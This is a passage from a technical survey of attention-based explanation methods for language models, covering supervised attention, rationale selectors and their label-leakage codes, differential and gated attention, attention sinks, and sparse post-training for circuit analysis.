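The comparison with LIME is the most useful test of faithfulness, because both explanations describe the same model. In ordinary BERT, attention scored 0.011 higher than LIME on comprehensiveness, but in supervised BERT it scored 0.076 lower. In the recurrent network, attention was already 0.030 behind LIME, and supervision widened the gap to 0.062. Supervision therefore made attention a worse guide to these models relative to LIME, which could have been run on any of them.

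### Teaching a single head

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised just one of BERT's 144 attention heads. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the classifier reads the marker's final vector. Their method, supervised rational attention (SRA), takes the weights aᵢ that this marker gives to the L tokens and compares them with a mask rᵢ, which is 1 if at least half of the annotators highlighted the token and 0 otherwise:

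attention loss = (1/L) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

The attention weights add up to 1, so they cannot match a mask with several 1s. For a mask of (1, 1, 0), the best weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), which still leave a loss of 0.17. The loss is therefore lowest when attention is spread evenly over the marked words.

On HateXplain, raising λ from 0 to 10 increased the overlap with the marks from 0.122 to 0.648. The classifier's F1 score went from 67.1 to 68.3 per cent. Across eleven values of λ, the F1 score ranged from 66.9 to 69.4 without a clear trend, and repeated runs at λ = 10 had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Supervision therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the small gain could be noise.

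The evidence on faithfulness is mixed, although Eilertsen and colleagues call the new explanations more faithful. SRA scored worse on comprehensiveness than ordinary BERT's attention did in the earlier experiments (0.417 against 0.447), but better on sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.057). On a Portuguese dataset, SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454, while on an ordinary model with the same encoder, LIME scored 0.909 and SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many partly masked versions of a text, scored 0.846. These figures compare different models, so they can't settle whether SRA's explanations are more faithful, but they don't support the claim.

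Eilertsen and colleagues also repeated the training with each of the 12 heads in one layer. The overlap with the marks was always between 0.648 and 0.657, which they take as a sign of robustness. But if any head can learn to attend to the marked words while the classifier performs as before, the head may be acting as an extra output that barely affects the verdict.

One of the paper's own examples supports this. The model correctly classed a post as normal when it used a reclaimed slur affectionately, but the supervised head still put 99 per cent of its attention on the slur. The head seems to have learned which words annotators tend to highlight in hateful posts.

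Highlights can be made plausible without changing the classifier. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) kept BERT frozen and trained a network of 417 parameters to predict human marks from BERT's attention. For each token, the network takes 24 weights as input, one in each direction between the token and the marker for each of the 12 heads in the last layer. After training on marks for sentiment and grammar, it reached an F1 score of 0.473 on HateXplain, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. Because BERT was frozen, none of this gain can have come from better reasoning by the classifier.

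### Whether the marks improve predictions

Human marks give the model extra information during training, so they could raise accuracy even if the heatmaps remain unfaithful. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this more broadly, with four small transformers on 14 tasks, including sentiment, hate speech, argument detection and finding names. They trained each model on each task three times with supervision of the last layer's attention and three times without.

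Supervision raised the average F1 score in six tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. These 27 gains, out of 56 model-task combinations, are about what one would expect if supervision made no difference. Only ten of the gains were consistent by a rough statistical check, five of them for BERT, and three runs are barely enough to support such a check.

BERT's best result came on argument detection, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains an argument about a given topic. Supervision raised its F1 score by 14 per cent on new topics, compared with 1 per cent on familiar ones. A classifier can do well on familiar topics by learning their vocabulary, and the marks may have reduced BERT's reliance on vocabulary. But the two models that read text only from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo, did not improve with the marks on this task.

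Accuracy losses are not typical either. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that supervision can make attention somewhat more plausible without reducing accuracy. It also finds that deep contextualisation harms plausibility, which agrees with the earlier experiments where encoders moved evidence away from the word it came from.

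Another difficulty is that people disagree about the evidence. On HateXplain's labels, agreement between annotators was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) objects that supervised attention usually assumes one correct label and one majority-vote rationale, which hides reasonable disagreement. Kamp and colleagues found that supervision mostly worked better with every word that any annotator had highlighted than with only the words they had all highlighted.

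### ATTUN

In fact-checking, the evidence is usually whole passages. A search system may return 20 to 40 passages for a claim, many of them irrelevant. A classifier then decides whether they support the claim, refute it, or leave it open. For the claim that Barack Obama was born in the US, the passages "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is in the US" are useful, but one about his 2008 election is irrelevant.

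Bussotti and Papotti (2025), in *Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers*, trained one model to give the verdict and identify the useful passages. They call it ATTUN, short for "attention tuning", and describe it as a module that directly modifies attention weights. In the architecture they set out, however, the module reads the weights, and the weights change only because training adds a loss:

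total loss = verdict loss + γ × evidence loss

For each head, the module averages the attention between the passage and the claim (or, in some versions, the whole input), then divides this by the same average for the claim's own tokens. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads yields 144 ratios per passage, which a linear layer turns into a usefulness score. The evidence loss compares this score with the human label, and its gradient flows back through the ratios into the attention heads.

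Bussotti and Papotti added ATTUN to three models and tested them on four datasets. These are the verdict accuracies, in per cent, without and with ATTUN:

| Dataset | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverous (Wikipedia) | 60 / 68 | 71 / 72 | 68 / 69 |
| SciFact (scientific papers) | 67 / 79 | 83 / 88 | 67 / 70 |
| FM2 (claims from a game) | 86 / 86 | 90 / 91 | 89 / 89 |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 79 / 83 | 79 / 90 | 78 / 78 |

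The headline gain of 18 per cent is a relative figure for RoBERTa on SciFact, where accuracy rose by 12 points. The median gain across the 12 combinations of model and dataset is 2 points, and three combinations gained nothing. Phi-4 mini, the only one of the three models that reads text from left to right, gained the least.

The other headline figure, a 51 per cent gain, is also relative. On Feverous, DeBERTa with ATTUN identified the useful passages with an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. A closer baseline is the ATTÆX variant, which trains the same kind of evidence module separately from the classifier. ATTUN beat it in all 12 combinations, with a median gain of about 26 points. Joint training makes the attention weights more useful for finding evidence.

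ATTUN's classifier is trained on evidence labels that the ordinary classifiers are not given, so the gain in accuracy may come from the extra annotation rather than from attention itself. Bussotti and Papotti also chose γ and other settings separately for each model and dataset. The F1 score for useful passages measures only plausibility. Their main experiments do not test the claim of more faithful explanations, because they do not remove the passages that ATTUN selects to see whether the verdict changes.

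### Passing on only some of the words

A classifier with supervised attention still reads the whole text. Hard selection takes the other words away. A selector reads the text and gives each word a value zᵢ of 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and a predictor with an encoder of its own receives only the kept words:

z = selector(x)

ŷ = predictor(z ⊙ x)

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design. Nobody marks any words. The selector and the predictor learn together from the labels, and the loss rewards selections that are short, connected and sufficient for a good prediction:

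loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σᵢ zᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

The second term counts the kept words. The third counts the switches between keeping and dropping, so it favours phrases over scattered words. In "boring predictable film", the two terms add up to 2λ₁ + λ₂ if the first two words are kept, and 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ if the first and last are kept.

Gradients cannot pass through a choice between 0 and 1. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector output a probability for each word, draw a random selection, and measure the loss. Training then makes low-loss selections more likely and high-loss ones less likely. The signal is noisy because a single loss value scores the whole selection. If a draw keeps "boring" and "film" and predicts well, both words become more likely to be selected, even if only one of them helped. Sun and colleagues say a drawback of the approach is that it is difficult to train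 both parts at once from labels alone.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the coin flips with a random variable that gradients can pass through. It starts with a random number u between 0 and 1, and the selector sets two parameters, a and b, for each word:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2k − 0.1))

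The second line stretches k slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 1, k equals u, so z is exactly 0 in 8 per cent of draws and exactly 1 in another 8 per cent. By changing a and b, the selector can make either outcome almost certain. When z is between 0 and 1, it changes smoothly with a and b, which gives training a direct gradient. However, these intermediate values also let a word pass through at partial strength.

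The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that the sampled selector was about as accurate as a model with the full text while keeping at most 30 per cent of the words in most cases, and that the differentiable version was even more accurate.

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) avoided joint training in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their method, FRESH, trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and scores the words with any explanation method, such as attention or gradients. It then trains a second classifier on only the top-scoring words. They reported better predictions than with jointly trained selectors, though the second classifier was usually less accurate than one trained on full texts.

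FRESH also tests whether the words that attention highlights are enough for a second classifier to make the prediction. Suppose the first classifier has moved the evidence from "boring" into the vector at "film", so that "film" gets the highest weight. The second classifier then receives only the word "film", which contains none of that evidence. Poor highlights therefore lower accuracy in FRESH, but not in an ordinary attention model.

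### What the guarantee covers

Hard selection removes the unselected words before the predictor's encoder runs, so the predictor sees only the kept words and, if dropped words leave blanks, where the kept words stood. Two texts with the same kept words in the same places must therefore get the same prediction, whatever else they contain. Sparsemax and entmax cannot guarantee this, because they set weights to zero after an encoder has mixed information from different words.

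The guarantee does not cover the selector, which reads the whole text. Consider two reviews:

| Review | Kept by the selector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "Boring, predictable film." | the comma | negative |
| "Gripping, original film." | the full stop | positive |

The selector classifies each review itself and signals the result by selecting a comma for negative or a full stop for positive, a code the predictor has learned. If the selector classifies 90 per cent of reviews correctly, the predictor will also be 90 per cent accurate. Although the prediction depends only on the selected punctuation mark, that mark is worthless as an explanation.

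If this arrangement predicts as well as keeping the evidence words, it even has a lower training loss. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.01, keeping "boring" and "predictable" adds a penalty of 0.05. That counts two words and three switches, since the comma between them is dropped. Keeping only the comma adds 0.03, and keeping only the full stop adds 0.02.

Editing the dropped words can reveal the problem, but testing sufficiency cannot, because the predictor by construction gives the same answer from the kept words alone. Suppose the selector keeps only the comma in "boring, predictable". If someone changes the words to "gripping, original" and leaves the comma in place, the selector switches to the full stop and the prediction flips, even though an explanation that shows only the comma implies that the prediction should not change.

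Experiments show that such codes can work. The same punctuation code produced misleading scores on the evaluation metric that Hsia and colleagues examined. In *FR: Folded Rationalization with a Unified Encoder*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) planted a code in a jointly trained model. They first taught the selector to keep a review's opening word for one class and drop it for the other, then let normal training continue. When the initial training was strong enough, the standard model remained accurate, but its selections lost most of their overlap with human marks. This shows that joint training may fail to remove an existing code, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

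### Repairs and their cost

The simplest solution is to train the selector and the predictor separately. In FRESH, the word scores are fixed before the second classifier starts training, so the two can't jointly learn to encode the label in the choice of words. A weaker form of leakage is still possible if the first classifier happens to highlight different kinds of words in positive and negative reviews, because the second can learn that pattern.

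Human marks can also keep the selector from encoding the label in its choice of words, but they are expensive. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, instead used Lei and colleagues' selector to generate marks automatically for tasks with plenty of labelled text. Any such code in the selections would then end up in the training data for the attention weights.

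Other repairs keep joint training but restrict it:

- Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) added an opponent that tries to predict the label from the dropped words. After the selector keeps only the comma, "boring", "predictable" and "film" are left over, the opponent succeeds, and the selector pays a penalty.
- Folded rationalization makes the selector and the predictor share one encoder, which gives the predictor less freedom to develop a private reading of punctuation.
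- *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) aims to keep the selected words aligned with the full input. One way to enforce such alignment is to have a classifier trained on full texts check the selection. A lone comma would tell that classifier nothing.

The alignment check can miss a subtler failure, in which the selector predicts the label itself and keeps only words that support it. For the review "superb acting, dull plot", it can keep only "dull" if it predicts "negative", or only "superb" if it predicts "positive". Both words are real evidence, and a classifier trained on full texts would interpret each of them correctly. But the hard part of the task was weighing the acting against the plot, and the selected words don't show how the selector did that. An opponent that reads the dropped words may lead the selector to keep both, which would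 make selections longer.

An ordinary classifier that reads the whole text is a fairer baseline for these repairs than the unrepaired model. A selector that encodes the label in its choice of words can match a full-text model by selecting a single comma, so a repaired model may score lower than the one it replaces only because it can no longer pass on the label this way. The accuracy lost relative to the ordinary classifier depends on how much of the text the selector may keep and how widely the evidence is spread. The loss may be close to zero for a review with one decisive phrase, but dropping most of the words must lower accuracy when the verdict rests on many small hints.

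## Differential and gated attention in language models

Researchers developed differential and gated attention to make language models predict better, not to explain them. But they and others who use these designs also report attention maps with less weight on irrelevant tokens, including attention sinks such as the first token.

### Why heads need a sink

Softmax weights add up to one even when nothing in the text matters to a head. A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones has nothing to do at most positions, but it still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it, and its value vector is usually close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives what follows if the sink has weight a₀:

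head output ≈ (1 − a₀) × weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors

If the sink receives 90 per cent of the attention, the words of "boring predictable film" share the remaining 10 per cent, and their weights fall from 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12 to 0.053, 0.035 and 0.012. The sink therefore reduces the head's output, so a large weight on it means that the head is adding little, not that the first token is important evidence.

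*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a toy task in which a head should act only at one trigger position. It proves that a softmax model can reach low loss only if the head attends strongly to a sink token at every other position. At those positions, a trained single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the first token. The same model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, did the task about as well with almost no weight on that token. Sparsemax and entmax would not remove the pressure to form a sink, because their weights also sum to one.

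The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes between remedies that replace the sink with an explicit control, such as a gate or a learned bias, and those that remove its cause by changing softmax or pre-training. A learned bias b adds one term to the bottom of the softmax formula:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

With b = 3, the three example words get weights of 0.11, 0.07 and 0.02. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that weights computed this way equal the ordinary weights multiplied by a gate, σ(log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − b), which is 0.20 here. The gate shrinks every weight by the same factor, so for given scores it changes neither the ranking of the words nor a heatmap whose colours are scaled to the largest weight.

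### Subtracting one attention map from another

Tianzhu Ye and colleagues introduced differential attention in *Differential Transformer* (2024) to reduce the weight on irrelevant context, which they call attention noise. Each head computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys, then applies their difference to a single set of value vectors:

output = (softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ × softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)) V

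All heads in a layer share a learned λ, which starts at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the last. Ye and colleagues compare the design to noise-cancelling headphones. If both attention maps give an irrelevant word similar weight, the subtraction removes much of that weight.

Suppose the main map is (0.53, 0.35, 0.12), the subtracted map is (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) and λ is 0.5. The result is (0.43, 0.20, −0.13), which sums to 1 − λ = 0.50. The negative weight means that the head subtracts 0.13 times the third word's value vector from its output. The word therefore still affects the output, but its weight cannot be read as a share of importance. In the small classifier, "film" had a second factor of +0.5 and pushed slightly towards a positive verdict. With a weight of −0.13, it contributes about −0.07 and pushes towards a negative verdict.

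Anyone who draws a heatmap of these weights has to decide what to do with the minus sign, and the choice changes the picture:

| Treatment of the weights | "boring" | "predictable" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by their sum | 86% | 40% | −26% |
| Ignore the signs, then rescale | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| Set negative weights to zero, then rescale | 68% | 32% | 0% |

If a reader ignores the signs, "film" looks more important than it did under softmax, where its weight was 12 per cent. A net weight of zero is easier to interpret. Because both maps use the same value vectors, a word whose weights cancel drops out of the weighted sum, even if both weights are large.

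### Lower loss and better retrieval

Ye and colleagues trained ordinary and differential models with 0.8 billion to 13 billion parameters in the same way. According to their fitted curves, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches the loss of an ordinary one with 11 billion. At 3 billion parameters, a differential model trained on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 251 billion.

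In a comparison of models with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss was 3.062 with differential attention and 3.087 without it. Differential attention also rescales each head's output to a standard size. Without that step, its loss rose to 3.122, worse than the ordinary model's. Adding the step to an ordinary model made almost no difference. The gain therefore depends on combining the subtraction with the rescaling.

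The largest improvements came in retrieval. When the researchers hid six numbers in a text of 4,000 tokens and asked each model for two of them, the differential model was 85 per cent accurate and the ordinary one 55 per cent. When they hid eight numbers in 64,000 tokens and asked for one, the differential model scored 86 per cent and the ordinary one 52 per cent.

The conference version of *Differential Transformer* (2025) also reports how attention was distributed in the retrieval task. Depending on its position, the answer received 27 to 40 per cent of the normalised attention in the differential model, compared with 3 to 9 per cent in the ordinary one. Irrelevant context received 1 or 2 per cent in the differential model, down from around 50 per cent in the ordinary one.

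This is good evidence that the attention map is cleaner, since the location of the answer is known. However, the exact shares depend on how the normalisation treats negative weights. If the shares add up to one, 59 to 72 per cent of the differential model's attention went to neither the answer nor the irrelevant context. The measurement shows that the answer gets more weight, but not that the weights correctly rank words by how much the model relied on them.

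### Whether the subtraction makes attention sparser

*DiffCLIP* (2025), which adds differential attention to a model of images and text, repeats the earlier claim that the attention maps are cleaner, describing them as often sparser and more focused. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) checked this claim on a differential language model they trained themselves, because the original weights were not public.

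Except in the bottom layers, the differential attention model had fewer near-zero weights than an ordinary transformer, and its attention was generally more spread out. A substantial fraction of the tokens had negative weights. The two attention maps agreed more on unimportant tokens than on the most attended ones, so subtracting one from the other cancelled some of the weight on unimportant tokens, but the result was often negative rather than zero.

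This finding is compatible with the retrieval result, because an attention map can put more weight on the answer and still have many small positive and negative weights elsewhere. But it undermines the general claim that differential attention is sparser. Kong and colleagues caution that models of other sizes or trained on other data may behave differently.

They attribute the better performance partly to the negative weights, which let a head subtract misleading context instead of just ignoring it. If they are right, the weights that help performance also make the map harder to read. They also found that the heads were less redundant and more equal in importance, which could make it harder to find a small circuit. *NDT* (2026), a paper on sentiment analysis, offers another alternative to the noise-cancelling account. It proposes that the two maps specialise in different aspects of the text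 and that a model benefits from combining them constructively.

Kong and colleagues also developed DEX, which adds a similar operation to a finished model. It leaves the softmax map in place and subtracts a learned transformation of each selected head's output, O:

new output = O − λ f(O)

A heatmap of the softmax weights does not show the subtraction. After brief further training, DEX raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 benchmarks from 60.2 to 64.2, compared with 61.9 for the best ordinary fine-tuning method on the same data.

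That lead comes from a single benchmark, WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Without it, DEX averages 64.3, and LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, averages 64.4. Kong and colleagues believe that DEX does well on WSC because it can represent negative relevance. But WSC is a two-choice test, and LoRA scored 36.5 and DEX 63.5. These scores add up to 100, as they would if one model gave the same answer to every question and the other always gave the opposite answer.

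### The second version

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed the rescaling of each head's output. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 unrelated tokens, their value vectors largely average out, and rescaling enlarges what remains about 90 times. This enlargement made large training runs unstable.

The change also affects how to interpret the attention map. In the original design, a head whose two maps nearly cancelled could still have a strong effect, because rescaling compensated for its small weights, which no longer happens in the new version. The model also computes a separate λ between 0 and 1 for each token and head, so a head can reduce its output almost to zero without an attention sink. Ye and colleagues point out that the learned bias in OpenAI's gpt-oss models also allows this.

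In January 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that after a trillion training tokens, the new version's loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's. The experiments were still running at the time. They write that the design can help eliminate attention sinks, but they report no measurements of them. They also describe differential attention's sparsity as comparable to the baseline's, a weaker claim than the one in the original paper.

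### Gating the output of each head

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and gave each head a learned gate instead:

gated output = σ(xW) ⊙ Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Here x is the vector at the query position, W is a learned matrix, and σ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1. The gate can have one value for the whole head or a separate value for each entry of the head's output vector.

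The table compares versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, each trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| One value per entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
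| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same values for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

Extra capacity does not explain the gain. One gate value per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, while adding 201 million parameters for more heads to a model without gating only lowered perplexity to 5.953. Gating also helped when smaller models with and without it were exactly equal in size, lowering perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens.

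The attention sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, and that gate depends on the current token and can fall almost to zero. Qiu and colleagues write that gating the value vectors does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their results this attention falls from 46.7 to 29.7 per cent.

A gate can also improve a model without making its attention map much cleaner. The gate that never falls below 0.5 leaves the attention sink almost intact, yet it achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linear step that a gate adds between two linear ones.

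On RULER, a test of long-text skills, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts they had trained on. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the scores fell to 58.8 and 31.7. The sink therefore seems to do little harm at lengths the models trained on. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) objects that the evidence stops at 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters, short of what developers now deploy. The Qwen3-Next models already use the gate, according to the conference abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*.

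### Reading the map together with the gate

An ordinary head with 90 per cent of its weight on an empty sink produces the same output as a gated head with no sink and a gate of 0.10. The ordinary head's heatmap shows that the head is nearly idle. The gated head's heatmap looks much cleaner but doesn't show this, because it leaves out the gate.

When each head has a single gate value, the correction is to multiply the head's attention weights by that value. In a head with a gate of 0.05, a weight of 0.53 on "boring" is effectively 0.027. In a head with a gate of 0.9, a weight of 0.20 is effectively 0.18, almost seven times as much.

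When the gate has a separate value for each vector entry, no single number can correct the attention map, and the map can even rank the words within a head in the wrong order. Suppose "boring" has a weight of 0.7 and the value vector (2, 0), while "predictable" has a weight of 0.3 and the value vector (0, 2). A gate of (0.1, 0.9) reduces their contributions to (0.14, 0) and (0, 0.54), so "predictable" contributes almost four times as much as "boring" despite its lower weight.

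The formula allows an exact correction within one layer. All words in the sum share the same gate, so the gate can multiply each value vector before the addition instead of the total afterwards. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights then work with the gated vectors and can also handle negative attention weights.

### The missing faithfulness tests

A literature search found no direct faithfulness tests of differential or gated attention. Researchers have shown that these designs can produce cleaner attention maps, but not that the maps are better explanations.

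A sharp, stable attention map does not always show what a model depends on. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines a detector of fake speech that attends to the 13 layers of a pre-trained encoder. The detector's attention map was sharply defined and barely changed when the researchers resampled the recordings. They then removed each layer in turn and compared the rise in errors with the attention on that layer. In one of the two settings they tested, the map was no guide to which layers the detector depended on.

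A similar test could be run on gated language models. Researchers could delete words in order of their attention weights, then repeat the deletions in order of the gated contributions. Using both rankings on the same model would avoid comparing scores across architectures and would show how much a reader misses by looking at the attention map without the gate.

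## Removing most attention connections from a trained language model

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues give every attention connection a switch that is either on or off, whereas Qiu and colleagues' gates turn the output of a whole attention head up or down. They train a finished language model further so that it turns off as many connections as possible while predicting text about as well as before. Draye, Lei and colleagues aim to make the model's circuits small enough to study.

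The method is adapted from SPARTAN, a world model that Lei, Schölkopf and Posner introduced in 2025. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, and SPARTAN uses sparse attention to show which objects in the scene affect one another.

### How the switches work

Penalising softmax weights would only make them small, and information could still pass through. Draye and colleagues therefore sample a switch Aᵢⱼ for each edge from position j to position i:

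Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), otherwise 0

head output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ are ordinary softmax weights. The same queries and keys determine both the weights and the switches, so the method adds no parameters and can load the original model directly. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, a smooth approximation of the random on-off choice, to compute gradients.

A GPT-2 head has 64-dimensional queries and keys, so it divides their dot products by 8 before the softmax. If "boring", "predictable" and "film" have scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 after this division, their dot products are 8.0, 4.8 and −4.0. Their switches are then on with probabilities 0.9997, 0.99 and 0.02, so the attention weights are nearly always 0.53, 0.35 and 0.

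Unlike entmax weights, these add up to less than one (0.88), because the method does not rescale them. Switching off the edge to "film" blocks the word's value vector, but "film" still slightly lowers the other two weights because softmax runs over all three words before the switches apply. Deleting "film" from the text would raise those weights to 0.60 and 0.40.

A head can also turn off completely. If all three dot products fall by 12, the softmax weights stay the same, but even the switch for "boring" is on just 2 per cent of the time. The head can therefore reduce its output without an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention on the first token fell sharply after the third layer and was about zero from the sixth layer on, whereas in the original it stayed high through the later layers.

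### Holding the loss near a target

The expected number of active edges is the sum of the switches' probabilities, which is 2.01 in the first example. Training minimises this number, added up over all layers, on the condition that the model's prediction loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice, it minimises

expected edges + λ × (loss − τ)

and adjusts λ as it goes. Suppose that switching off 100 edges would raise the loss by 0.01. This lowers the total only if λ is below 10,000. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. When the loss is below it, λ falls and the model sheds more edges. During OLMo's training, the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to remove edges eased automatically until the model recovered.

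Draye and colleagues also penalised differences between the sparse model's predictions and the original's, which made training more stable. They trained two models:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| What they trained | All weights | Added LoRA matrices |
| Sequence length | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
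| Edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets.

### Why they reject a fixed number of edges

A simpler rule, top-k attention, keeps the k highest-scoring edges at each position. Draye and colleagues argue that imposing it on a trained model severely degrades its performance, and that k is hard to choose because a small k removes necessary edges and a large one leaves too many to interpret.

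They also object that top-k gives every position in every head the same number of edges. In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible edges, because a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If 0.22 per cent of these are active, a head has four or five edges for the whole text, whereas top-k would keep 64 even with k = 1.

This last argument is weaker for OLMo. By the same calculation, 0.44 per cent of the possible edges in a 512-token text is about 578 per head, or slightly more than one per position. Top-k with k = 1 would keep about the right total but could not leave some heads idle and give others more edges. Draye and colleagues did not train a top-k model for comparison, so they have not tested their case against it.

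### Smaller circuits

In a toy example of the intended effect, the researchers trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one attention head per layer. One was ordinary, and the other had a fixed penalty on attention edges from the start of training. Both gave correct answers, but the ordinary model spread its attention over many positions.

The sparse model's attention resembled the addition method taught at school. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the digits added to produce it. In the second layer, it attended to the carry only when there was one. For example, in 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so the tens digit of the answer depends on the carried 1 as well as the 4 and the 3.

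For the language models, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts to look for circuits. In one prompt, demonstrations "lasted from the year 1363 to 13", so the next two digits should be 64 or higher. Its partner starts in 1301, which allows many more endings. They replaced the activity of one head at a time with its activity on the partner prompt and measured how much the model's preference for correct answers fell. They kept only the highest-ranked heads, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90 per cent of the preference. They repeated the procedure for attention edges.

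The sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads to copy a string of letters, while the original needed 61. Those nine heads mostly showed a known copying pattern, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance. On the other tasks, such as working out who receives a gift or completing a function's documentation, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

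The circuits' edge counts had to fall somewhat, because a circuit cannot contain edges that are switched off. Sparse training left GPT-2 with about 450 times fewer active edges and OLMo with about 230 times fewer, but the circuits shrank by a factor of 97 at most. A researcher therefore has fewer edges to examine, but each circuit takes up a larger share of the active edges than before. The number of heads is a better comparison because the sparse and original models have the same total, though some of the sparse model's heads are almost inactive.

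### Tracing concepts through attention

Draye and colleagues also examined GPT-2 with attribution graphs, which show how strongly one internal feature affects another. To obtain the features, they trained cross-layer transcoders to stand in for the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The transcoders represent each layer's computation with a few active features, such as one that responds to words about size.

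Attention heads carry a feature's influence from one position to another, and in an ordinary model that influence may be spread across dozens of heads. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer attention edges to account for 90 per cent of the influence between features. Skipping the switched-off edges cut the time to compute a graph from hours to minutes.

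For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small". All five moved information directly from the position of "large" to the last position. The original model needed more than forty heads. The sparse model's graph is easier to follow, but the graphs describe the transcoders' approximation of the model. Training transcoders for OLMo would also have cost too much.

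### What the model gave up

The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, although the paper claims to make attention sparse "without sacrificing performance". An increase of 0.02 raises GPT-2's perplexity by about 2 per cent, and an increase of 0.04 raises OLMo's by about 4 per cent. These increases are small, but about as large as the gain from differential attention.

Removing the connections may reduce accuracy more than reported, because the main comparison is with the original models, which did not get the extra training. An ordinary GPT-2 trained for another 1.2 million steps on the same 64-token texts might have reached a loss below 3.48. Draye and colleagues report that OLMo largely kept its scores on a subset of its original benchmarks, which makes a serious loss of ability unlikely.

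A preliminary experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was fairer, since both the dense and the sparse versions trained on 5 billion further tokens. On texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the sparse version was 91.9 per cent accurate at finding a hidden fact and 92.2 per cent at finding a passkey, compared with 91.8 and 92.5 per cent for the dense version. About 0.4 per cent of the sparse model's edges were active, which is an average of about 16 per position in each head for an 8,192-token text. If that percentage stays constant, longer texts will have more edges to read.

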